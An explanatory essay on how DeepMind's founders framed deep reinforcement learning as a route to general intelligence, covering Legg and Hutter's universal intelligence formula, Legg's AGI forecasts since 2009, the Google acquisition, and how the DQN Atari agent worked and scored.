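# How DeepMind's founders presented deep reinforcement learning as a step toward artificial general intelligence

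## What DeepMind's founders set out to build, and who paid for it

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company, in London in 2010. Their aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do, rather than a single task such as playing chess. Few researchers stated that aim publicly at the time. The founders argued that a machine that learns from reward could become general. In 2013 they first described a program that learned to play Atari video games, and they presented it as an early result. Google bought the company in January 2014 and still owns it, under the name Google DeepMind.

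Hassabis came to AGI from computer games. *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), a Kurzweil Library interview with him, gives 2005 as the year he turned from narrow AI in games to AGI. He then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, because he thought it would be "crazy to ignore the brain". Legg, a machine learning researcher from New Zealand, came to it from theory. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won a $10,000 Singularity prize, according to the bibliography of *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, left Oxford without finishing his degree in philosophy and theology, and began a career in public service by founding a counselling service for young Muslims.

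Only Legg's job has stayed much the same. Suleyman left DeepMind for another post at Google in 2019, as Hassabis announced in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019). He now runs Microsoft's AI division, according to Herrera's *Microsoft AI chief* (2026). Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

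In reinforcement learning, the method at the centre of the founders' case, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It acts, receives a number that measures how well it is doing, and shifts toward the actions that led to higher numbers, without being shown the right move. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers does this learning from raw input, such as the pixels on a screen.

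### Legg's definition of intelligence

The theoretical half of the case predates the company. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) summarized what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Marcus Hutter, a machine learning theorist, had supervised Legg's thesis.

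Under that definition, an agent needs some way to know its goal. A programmer could build the goal in, but then the agent could never have a different one. A person could explain the goal in words, but only to an agent that already understands language. Legg and Hutter instead used rewards, as trainers do with dogs, which understand little language. Their agent receives rewards through a dedicated channel, separate from its observations. It always seeks more reward, but whoever designs the environment decides what earns it.

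Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player wins a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, the best guess may be zero or two, and an attentive player will learn this after some rounds. Legg and Hutter thought that, with a little imagination, almost any game, problem or test could be described in the same way.

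They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent: any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment: a rule that produces an observation and a reward after each action.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
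- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit needed to describe the environment, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits counts for about a millionth. Some such weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally.

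The cap of 1 on total reward settles how Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence weighs early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round. A second spends 80 rounds exploring, earning 0.2 per round on average, and then earns 1.0 every round. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Which one is more intelligent depends on how much later rewards count, and Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition to include a setting for this that anyone could adjust. So they left the weighting to the environments, each of which must make its rewards shrink fast enough to keep the total within 1.

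Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low on this measure. It excels at chess, a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and is useless everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever brought the most reward. That program is poor at nearly everything, but it can pick up simple regularities wherever they occur.

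Someone who held this definition had reason to build a reward-seeking learner. If intelligence is expected reward across all environments, the most intelligent possible agent is the one with the highest expected reward. Hutter had already described that agent in theory, named it AIXI, and proved it optimal. An engineer would then try to get as close to AIXI as a real computer allows.

However, the formula is a weaker argument for a method than it looks. It grades agents by what they achieve and, as Legg and Hutter point out, places no limits on how they work inside. A hand-written system, or one that learned mostly by copying people, would get full credit for any reward it collected. Using reward to measure agents doesn't show that reward is the best way to train them, and the founders needed evidence for that claim that no definition could supply.

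The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and makes the next one 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so, the argument goes, a measure of intelligence should reward the same preference. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has force, because 10 and 58 are both consistent with the four numbers and the preference for 10 comes from the person answering. An agent that does well under Legg and Hutter's weights suits a world where simple patterns are common. Ours may be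 such a world, but that claim needs its own support.

The main limit is practical. Legg and Hutter state plainly that no general procedure can compute K, the length of the shortest program for a given description, so the weights, and therefore the score, can only be approximated. Legg was still working on this a year after DeepMind was founded. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) conceded that it was "not straightforward" to get a usable test out of the definition, and warned that without a more precise idea of intelligence, the search for generally intelligent machines would lack reliable ways to measure progress. The formula also places agents on a scale without mentioning humans or marking the point at which a machine becomes "general", so it can't be used by itself to determine when AGI has arrived.

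### Hassabis and the brain's algorithms

Hassabis supplied the other half of the plan, which was where to look for the components of a general intelligence. He presented it on 14 August 2010 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference on the prospect of machines overtaking human intelligence. DeepMind was officially founded weeks later, on 23 September.

In the talk he turned down two routes. One was the older tradition of AI, in which programmers write down facts and logical rules by hand. The other was to copy the brain's wiring neuron by neuron. He had been blunt about the second in the Kurzweil Library interview two days earlier, where he said that people using that kind of method, such as the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, were "at least 50 years away" from AGI. (He attached no date to his own approach.)

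He wanted to take the level in between from neuroscience, meaning the procedures the brain follows, regardless of which cells run them. Silicon has different constraints from tissue, so he expected the engineered version to work differently in detail. His main example of an unsolved problem in the interview was the step from perception to concepts. He said machine learning had no good algorithm for getting from camera images to an abstract idea such as what a city is. The closest example he could give was HMAX, a visual recognition system from Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT, modeled on the brain's visual system.

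The talk also dealt with memory. After a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region needed for forming memories, fire again during sleep in the same order, but faster. The animal seems to practice many times from one experience. Engineers can borrow this idea without copying the neurons themselves, and DeepMind's Atari agent later used a version of it called experience replay.

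Rewards don't come up in the August interview, though later accounts tend to merge the two founders' ideas as if deep reinforcement learning had been the whole plan from the start. The ideas fit well together, but neither implies the other. Legg's theory defined an agent that seeks reward in any environment, but didn't specify how that agent would work internally. Hassabis had a list of abilities to take from the brain but, in this interview at least, didn't explain in general terms what the finished agent would be trying to do.

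### "Solve intelligence"

The company's slogan is harder to date than its aim. The earliest dated use seems to be on DeepMind's home page in a copy archived on 13 October 2014, which reads "Our Mission: Solve Intelligence". By then Google had owned the company for nearly nine months. The home page that reporters quoted at the time of the sale was more modest: it described general-purpose learning algorithms whose first uses would be in simulations, e-commerce and games. (Even the founding date wobbles. The October 2014 page puts it in 2011, while Hassabis has since given 2010, in line with the official date.)

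Hassabis used the longer form of the mission at a Google event in 2015, where IBTimes UK reported him saying that DeepMind aimed to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". Another version ended with making the world a better place. He also said at the event that the founders had meant to create "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI", and that DeepMind now had over 100 researchers with doctorates working on it. The comparison fairly describes how the company was organised, with many specialists under one roof working towards a single distant goal, but it makes the science sound more advanced than it was. NASA's engineers in 1961 knew their destination and the physics needed to get there, whereas Legg had written in 2011 that his field lacked a precise definition of what researchers were looking for.

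In December 2019, Hassabis wrote that the mission since the start had been to answer the world's biggest questions "by understanding and recreating intelligence itself", and recalled a tiny start-up in "a very unfashionable area". Records from 2010 and 2011 support the substance of this account. Hassabis was talking about AGI before the company existed, and Legg was writing about generally intelligent machines from a DeepMind address soon after. The records don't show that the founders were already using the mission's famous wording, which has kept changing. In August 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running the unit from Hassabis, told staff that its mission "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" had not changed.

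### Early investors

DeepMind needed investors willing to back a company with no product and a goal that might take decades. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, put in early money through his venture capital firm, Founders Fund. Thiel also backed the Singularity Summit, and Hassabis has said in later interviews that this was part of the reason for speaking there. By his own account, Hassabis got Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess instead of pitching a company. Later backers included Elon Musk, Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn, and Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing. On its 2014 home page, DeepMind thanked "iconic technology entrepreneurs and investors" without naming any.

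The fullest recent history, Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, also relies heavily on Hassabis's memory. It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, along with interviews with others, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. It is therefore a better source for what Hassabis now thinks he was doing in 2010 than for what he told investors then.

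### The sale to Google

In January 2014 Google confirmed that it had bought DeepMind, whose best-known result was a program that played seven Atari games. Google did not confirm the price, but press reports put it between $400 million and $660 million. The technology site Re/code reported $400 million and The Information more than $500 million, while the Guardian's headline figure was £400 million, or about $660 million at the time. A year later IBTimes UK gave £300 million, which is close to The Information's figure in pounds.

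Hassabis publicly explained the sale to Google by saying that the two companies' missions matched. Google wanted to organise the world's information, and he said in 2015 that AGI was "a process that automatically converts unstructured information into actionable knowledge". This definition is noticeably different from a machine that can do whatever people can do, and it would appeal to the new owner. In other interviews he has given more practical reasons, chiefly Google's computing power and the freedom to stop raising money. These seem like reasons any research start-up could give, but they mattered more for one with no revenue in sight.

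The founders also asked for safeguards. The Information reported in 2014 that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Of the three founders, Suleyman pressed Google hardest for the board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book. Hassabis later confirmed that the board existed, but neither company published a list of its members.

Hal Hodson described a stronger arrangement in "DeepMind and Google: the battle to control artificial intelligence", a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843. He wrote that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale, which gave the ethics board, rather than Google's ordinary management, control of any AGI that DeepMind might build. If so, this was a remarkable concession for a buyer to make. But the account depends on unnamed sources and neither company has released the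 text, so the board's powers are not well supported, although its existence is.

Later events suggest that the founders did not think whatever written agreement they had was enough. DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for more independence, and considered a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. According to the same report, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work, which is nearly the reverse of the arrangement Hodson described.

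Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as an effort to avoid falling behind competitors. Since August 2026, the unit's head has been a Google senior vice president who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios. Neither company has said whether the 2014 agreement is still in force.

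## Why Shane Legg expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028

Legg predicted a date for AGI long before he co-founded DeepMind. At the end of each year he reviewed his predictions on his blog, and the review for 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, contains his fullest argument from the time. He wrote it nine months before DeepMind was founded, while working under the neuroscientist Peter Dayan at University College London's Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience and machine learning.

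Legg argued that computers would soon be fast enough, that neuroscientists already understood one important part of the brain's design, and that machine learning would probably supply a substitute for the part they didn't understand.

### Enough computing power

Legg started from a graph of the world's fastest computers over fifty years, scored on LINPACK, a test that times a machine on a large set of linear equations. Their speed had grown exponentially. He expected it to reach about 10^18 operations a second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. (People had told him in 1990 and again in 2000 that the growth couldn't last another decade, and he enjoyed pointing this out.)

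The first of those dates was about two years too early. At the end of 2020, Japan's Fugaku led the TOP500 supercomputer ranking at 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first machine in the ranking to pass 10^18 in May 2022. Legg's forecast required a 570-fold increase over the decade, and the actual increase was about 250-fold, a small miss for a ten-year forecast. The ranking's benchmark, LINPACK, also understates the computing power available for AI, because it uses high-precision arithmetic and neural networks can run at much lower precision.

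Legg concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He added, however, that faster machines would help with the search and make inefficient algorithms practical. This qualification has held up better than his conclusion, since Hassabis was still calling computing power the biggest bottleneck in April 2026, as the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

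One reader of the post, Aron, objected that engineers must be building hardware the wrong way, since the brain runs on 30 watts. Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its clock speed. A chip with 100 times as many cores, each running at a tenth of the speed, would therefore use the same energy but do ten times as much work on problems that can be split into parallel parts. Graphics cards were already moving in this direction. Legg had also read a paper in which such cards sped up the training of deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, about 100 times. This was arguably a better clue to the following decade than the supercomputer graph, since AI companies went on to train their models on graphics chips.

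### The part of the brain that learns from reward

Most of what Legg learned in 2009 was neuroscience, and it persuaded him that the brain was "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". He saw a system for reinforcement learning underneath the systems for perception and movement, and he thought it was essentially a type of temporal-difference learning.

Temporal-difference learning corrects a prediction of future reward by comparing it with a slightly later prediction. Suppose a program playing a board game gives its current position a 0.5 chance of winning. It moves, the opponent replies, and it gives the new position 0.8. It doesn't have to wait for the end of the game to learn that 0.5 was probably too low. It can correct the earlier estimate at once:

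new V(A) = V(A) + α × (r + γ × V(B) − V(A))

V(A) and V(B) are the estimates for the earlier and later positions, r is any reward received in between, γ sets how much later rewards count, and α sets how large a correction to make. With no reward yet, γ at 1 and α at 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position rises from 0.5 to 0.53. Over many games, wins and losses come to affect the estimates for early positions.

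Neuroscientists had good evidence that something like this happens in animals. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Dayan and Read Montague argued that the firing of dopamine cells in monkeys tracks the quantity in the brackets, the gap between the two predictions. Legg listed other features that a designer would want in a sophisticated learner and that researchers had reported in the brain. These included internal rewards for informative cues, a way of tracking uncertainty, and the ability to switch between planning with a model of the world and repeating what had worked. When he asked leading experts whether they would understand reinforcement learning in the brain within ten years, they said they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked.

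Many people had told Legg that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, and he thought these findings answered them. He wrote in the comments that each such hint narrows the range of designs that might work. He was right that the brain's use of reinforcement learning makes it a reasonable component to try, but that doesn't show how much of human intelligence depends on it. Rats also have a dopamine system, so having one isn't enough for human-level intelligence.

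### The part nobody understood

Legg called the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, "the really tough nut to crack". It handles much of perception, language and planning. He doubted that neuroscientists studying it would help AGI researchers much for at least five years. Detailed wiring diagrams were coming, but he thought researchers would learn little from them without better observations of the cortex at work.

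He therefore expected engineers to work around the problem. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce "hierarchical temporal generative models" good enough to do what the cortex does. A generative model learns the patterns in its data well enough to produce new examples. Legg wanted one that handled sequences in time and described them at several levels, such as the sounds, words and sentences of speech. He named deep belief networks, temporal graphical models, liquid computation and slow feature analysis as lines of research that might lead there.

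None of the four turned out to be the main route. But language models, which learn to predict sequences of text, fit his description of the function quite well, and they were improving fast when his ten-year period ended in 2019. This guess, which wasn't about reinforcement learning, is the most impressive one in the post.

### A date older than its reasons

In a 2009 post, Legg wrote that he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for the previous ten years. Much of the post discusses neuroscience that was new to him that year, so the date can't have come from the neuroscience.

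In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg said he formed the belief around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil persuaded him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. This growth would make algorithms that could use them more valuable, so researchers would probably find some. During the 2020s it should then become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected big things to follow.

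That is a good account of what happened and a stronger argument than the one in the 2009 post, but it is a later recollection. The 2009 post confirms roughly how long ago the date was predicted and the emphasis on computing power, but it contains nothing about training on more than a lifetime's data.

### Objections in the comments

Legg gave a 90% chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In an early comment, Carl Shulman, who studied the risks of advanced AI, doubted that most people of similar ability and knowledge would agree. He said Legg needed a good explanation for why his conclusion differed from theirs.

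Legg answered that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and also thought about exponential growth in computing. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he conceded that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman offered Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist with strong expertise in AI and neuroscience, as a counterexample. He said Tenenbaum disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. He added that cognitive science was unlikely to help much with AGI and seemed to him "almost like philosophy rather than science", but admitted he hadn't had much exposure to it.

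Shulman made the stronger argument in this exchange. Tenenbaum's view is reported only secondhand, but Legg didn't ask about the reasons for it. He set it aside because of the field it came from, and he judged whose opinion counted partly by whether they had thought about the trends that made AGI look close. AGI could still arrive well inside his window, but he hadn't justified his 90% confidence.

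### The forecasts, and the 50% that wasn't on the blog

Legg has given several forecasts since, and people often run them together.

| Date | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009, blog | Roughly human-level AGI | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 |
| 2011, interview | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| 31 December 2011, blog | Human-level AGI | Log-normal, mode 2025, mean 2028 |
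| 31 December 2011, blog | Proto-AGI | Within eight years |
| October 2023, interview | AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025, podcast | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025, podcast | Full AGI | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| September 2026, press | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| 25 November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 (provisional) |

Legg is usually reported to have predicted on his blog a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023) dates the prediction to a 2011 blog post. On Google DeepMind's podcast, in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg himself confirmed the 50% figure and said listeners could find it "on my blog from 2009".

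Legg wrote that 2028 was his mean, the average of all possible years weighted by their probability. The year by which he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving is his median. The two differ when a distribution has a long tail on one side, and Legg explained in 2009 that the chance of AGI arriving in the 2030s made his mean later. He gave 2028 as the 50% date in a 2011 email interview with someone asking experts about the risks of AI.

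His post of 31 December 2011 makes it possible to work out the median, because there he named the shape of the distribution. In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the probability rises quickly to a peak and then tails off slowly. The calculation needs a date to count from. Legg didn't give one, so the start of 2012, the day after the post, is an assumption. It puts the mode at 13 years and the mean at 16:

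- mode = exp(μ − σ²) = 13
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2) = 16

Dividing the second line by the first gives exp(3σ²/2) = 16/13, so σ, which sets the width of the curve, is about 0.37. Then μ is about 2.70, and the median, exp(μ), is 14.9 years, or near the end of 2026. The 10% and 90% points, exp(μ ± 1.28σ), are 9.3 and 24 years, or early 2021 and early 2036.

Counting from 2000 instead, around when Legg first settled on 2025, keeps the median at the end of 2026 but moves the outer points to about 2019 and 2038.

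The popular version is wrong by only a year or two at the midpoint, but the difference in spread is much larger. The 10% and 90% points are 15 years apart on the blog's curve and 32 years apart in the interview. Legg told the interviewer that there was a 10% chance of waiting beyond 2050 for human-level AI, while the curve he published the same year puts that chance at under 1%. Both forecasts assumed no great catastrophe, so the gap doesn't come from different conditions. He probably didn't check one against the other. They can't both be his considered view, though, and the wider one partly answers Shulman's objection.

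### What counts as minimal AGI

Since at least 2025, Legg has used the 50% chance to refer to what he calls minimal AGI, an AI system that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". Full AGI would be able to do everything human minds have done, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies.

Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. In the first, the system takes a large battery of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which typical human performance is known, and fails if it falls short on any of them. If it passes, a team of people gets a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. They may look inside the system and try whatever they like. If they find no such task, Legg would call the system AGI for practical purposes.

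This supplies the threshold that Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence lacked. The formula's weights depend on program length, which varies with the choice of programming language, or "reference machine", and nothing in the theory determines that choice. Legg told Patel that he came to think human intelligence in a human-like world was the natural standard.

It is hard to say whether this is the same target as in 2011, because Legg hadn't defined the old one. He told the interviewer that year that "human level" was "a rather vague term", since a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. Matching a typical person is about the lowest bar the phrase allows, which makes the old dates easier to meet. Still, he gave Patel nearly the same definition in 2023, without the word "minimal". It is also harder to meet than it sounds, because a system that proves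 new theorems but can't count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram would fail. In December 2025, Legg gave roughly that counting task as an example of something AI did badly. Another was learning new skills over a long period, as people do in a new job.

### Where the dates stand now

The most likely year in Legg's forecast, 2025, has passed, and by his own definition AGI has not arrived. In 2009 he had predicted that "sceptics will deny that it's happened when it does", and in September 2026 he disputed claims that it had happened. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, announced that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that AGI was here. Legg told the Financial Times that this was premature and that he doubted Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*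 (2026). He still put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%.

Ten weeks later, on 25 November, he changed his estimate, putting the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He may have changed the deadline as well as the odds. In 2023 he joked to Patel that people would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, which suggests that "by 2028" included the whole of that year, whereas "before 2028" left only 13 months from the date of his new estimate.

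Hannah Fry, who hosts the DeepMind podcast, called Legg "incredibly consistent", and his date has barely changed. But to keep the same date as the years pass, he has had to become more optimistic about the years that remain. His 2011 probability curve put a 50% chance on AGI arriving by late November 2026, and only about 8 percentage points more on it arriving between then and the start of 2028. In late November 2026, anyone who still relies on that curve and agrees with Legg that AGI isn't here yet should therefore put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at about 15%. Legg puts it at 65%. His extra confidence must come from what he has seen AI systems do since 2011, so the new number shouldn't be treated as the old forecast coming true.

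Hassabis has shortened his forecast faster. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years. Two months later, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, and in October two to three, according to 澎湃新闻. The October forecast means late 2028 to late 2029. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), warns that other outlets give different figures for his earlier forecasts, so exactly how his forecast changed is uncertain.

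Hassabis also sets a higher bar for AGI than Legg's minimal version, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. The DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI that he and Legg direct with the Google executive James Manyika, uses a similar definition. In its launch essay, the institute concedes that current systems fail at some basic tasks but expects "those gaps to be closed soon", as Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). Hassabis's definition is close to Legg's full AGI, which in December 2025 Legg expected three to six years after minimal AGI. A year ago, Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by about the time Hassabis now expects AGI in his stricter sense.

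### The proto-AGI forecast

Legg made one prediction whose deadline has clearly passed. On 31 December 2011 he wrote that he expected to see an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, or by the end of 2019. He meant a single system with basic vision, hearing, language and control of movement, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

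By the deadline, researchers had built separate systems that learned some version of each of the four abilities. Neural networks recognised objects in photographs and turned speech into text. OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model from February 2019, could write a passable news story but could not see or move. That October, OpenAI showed a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube using learned vision and control. The system could not process language or sound, and a conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn.

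The forecast failed as written, even if a determined team might have joined the pieces together by 2019 and nobody was trying very hard. Legg had predicted that such a system would exist, and combining the abilities was much of what would have made it impressive. DeepMind's Gato, which handled images, text, games and a robot arm with one network, came in May 2022 and still couldn't process audio.

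In the 2011 interview, Legg also named a milestone closer to what DeepMind was about to attempt. He thought AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perceptual input and transfer its understanding from one game to another.

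## How the Atari agent worked and what its scores showed

DeepMind's attempt at Legg's milestone was the deep Q-network, or DQN, a program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reported results on seven games. Two years later, a larger DeepMind team published results on 49 games in the journal Nature. Both teams used the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs Atari games for research. Game companies had designed the games to challenge people, so the tests were not invented to suit DeepMind's method.

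### From the screen to an action

An Atari screen has 210 by 160 pixels and refreshes 60 times a second. DQN shrinks each picture to an 84 by 84 greyscale image and stacks four of these images, because a single one doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The stack goes into a convolutional network, a kind of neural network that detects small visual patterns and combines them into larger ones. The network produces one number for each available joystick action, and games have between 4 and 18 actions. That number, the Q-value, estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes the action now and plays as well as possible afterwards.

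The agent mostly takes the action with the highest number. The rest of the time it acts at random, which lets it stumble on things its current estimates would never lead it to try. During training the random share fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames and then stayed there. The agent normally repeats each choice for four frames, so it chooses 15 times a second. (In Space Invaders this made the lasers invisible, because they blinked in time with the skipped frames, so in 2013 the team used three.)

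DQN improves its estimates by temporal-difference learning, applied to actions rather than board positions:

- target: y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)
- loss: (y − Q(s, a))²

Here Q(s, a) is the current estimate for action a in situation s, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action available next. The reward is r, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The first line is called the Bellman target, after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

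Suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.99, the best next value is 5 and the current estimate is 4. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so the estimate is 1.95 too low and the loss is about 3.80. Training then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss. This moves the estimate part of the way from 4 to 5.95, and shifts the estimates for similar-looking screens too.

Scoring scales vary widely between games, so during training the team counted every gain in points as 1 and every loss as −1. This let them use the same settings for every game, but the agent couldn't distinguish large gains from small ones.

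### Why this kind of learning used to fail

Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned from reward, reached a superhuman level at backgammon in the 1990s, but early attempts to do the same for chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Researchers also showed that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that its estimates might never settle. Most of the field turned to simpler linear methods.

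One cause of unstable training is that consecutive frames look almost alike, so a network that learns from them in order learns nearly the same thing repeatedly. The agent's choices also change its data. If its estimates come to favour moving left, it will mostly see the left side of the screen, which can reinforce a bad habit. The target the network is trained to match also depends on the network itself. An update that raises the estimate for one moment often raises it for the next moment too, which raises the target again.

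Experience replay deals mainly with the first two problems. DQN stores the last million frames of play and trains on random samples of 32 moments, which mixes old situations with new ones. Hassabis had described the brain's version of this in his 2010 talk. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) addressed the moving target in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* by adding a second network, a frozen copy of the first that calculates the targets. They refreshed the copy only after a fixed number of updates, so the target stayed fixed between refreshes.

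Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions*, a post announcing the Nature paper, that performance deteriorated severely without replay. But the 2013 team acknowledged having no theoretical guarantee that the method would settle on good estimates, and researchers are still working on the problem. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) proposes another remedy and tests it on 26 Atari games.

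### Seven games in 2013

DQN beat an expert human player on three of the seven games and lost on four. The human figure is the median score after about two hours of play on each game. A human-normalised score puts the games on one scale, with random play at 0% and the human at 100%:

(agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

On Breakout this gives (168 − 1.2) ÷ (31 − 1.2), or about 560%. On Seaquest it gives (1,705 − 110) ÷ (28,010 − 110), or about 6%.

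| Game | Random | Human | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

The average of the last column is 143%, which is above the human level, but the median is only 53%. Breakout causes much of this gap, since the other six games average 73%. Averages in later Atari results can be skewed in the same way, because a score has no upper limit but can't fall much below zero even when the agent learns nothing.

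Mnih and colleagues were open about the three worst results and explained that those games require a long-term strategy. They were more generous about Beam Rider, calling 53% "close to human performance".

### What "human-level" meant in 2015

The Nature version had a bigger network and trained on 50 million frames per game instead of 10 million. It beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games, and its normalised score was at least 75% of a professional games tester's on 29. The team chose the settings by testing them on only five games and then kept them unchanged, so the results on the other 44 are good evidence that the method didn't need tuning for each game.

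In the paper, "human-level" meant scoring at least 75% as high as one professional player, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes with the sound off. This was a reasonable baseline, but "human-level" in the title means that DQN reached this threshold on a little over half the games, not that it played in a human way or matched the best human players.

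The paper's examples are a little flattering. Mnih and colleagues used River Raid, Boxing and Enduro to illustrate the variety of games in which DQN "excels", and Kumaran and Hassabis used the same three, but River Raid is below the human-level line in the paper's ranking. The top games, Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout, reward fast and accurate reactions. A person can press the fire button at most about ten times a second, according to the paper, while DQN could choose a new action 15 times a second.

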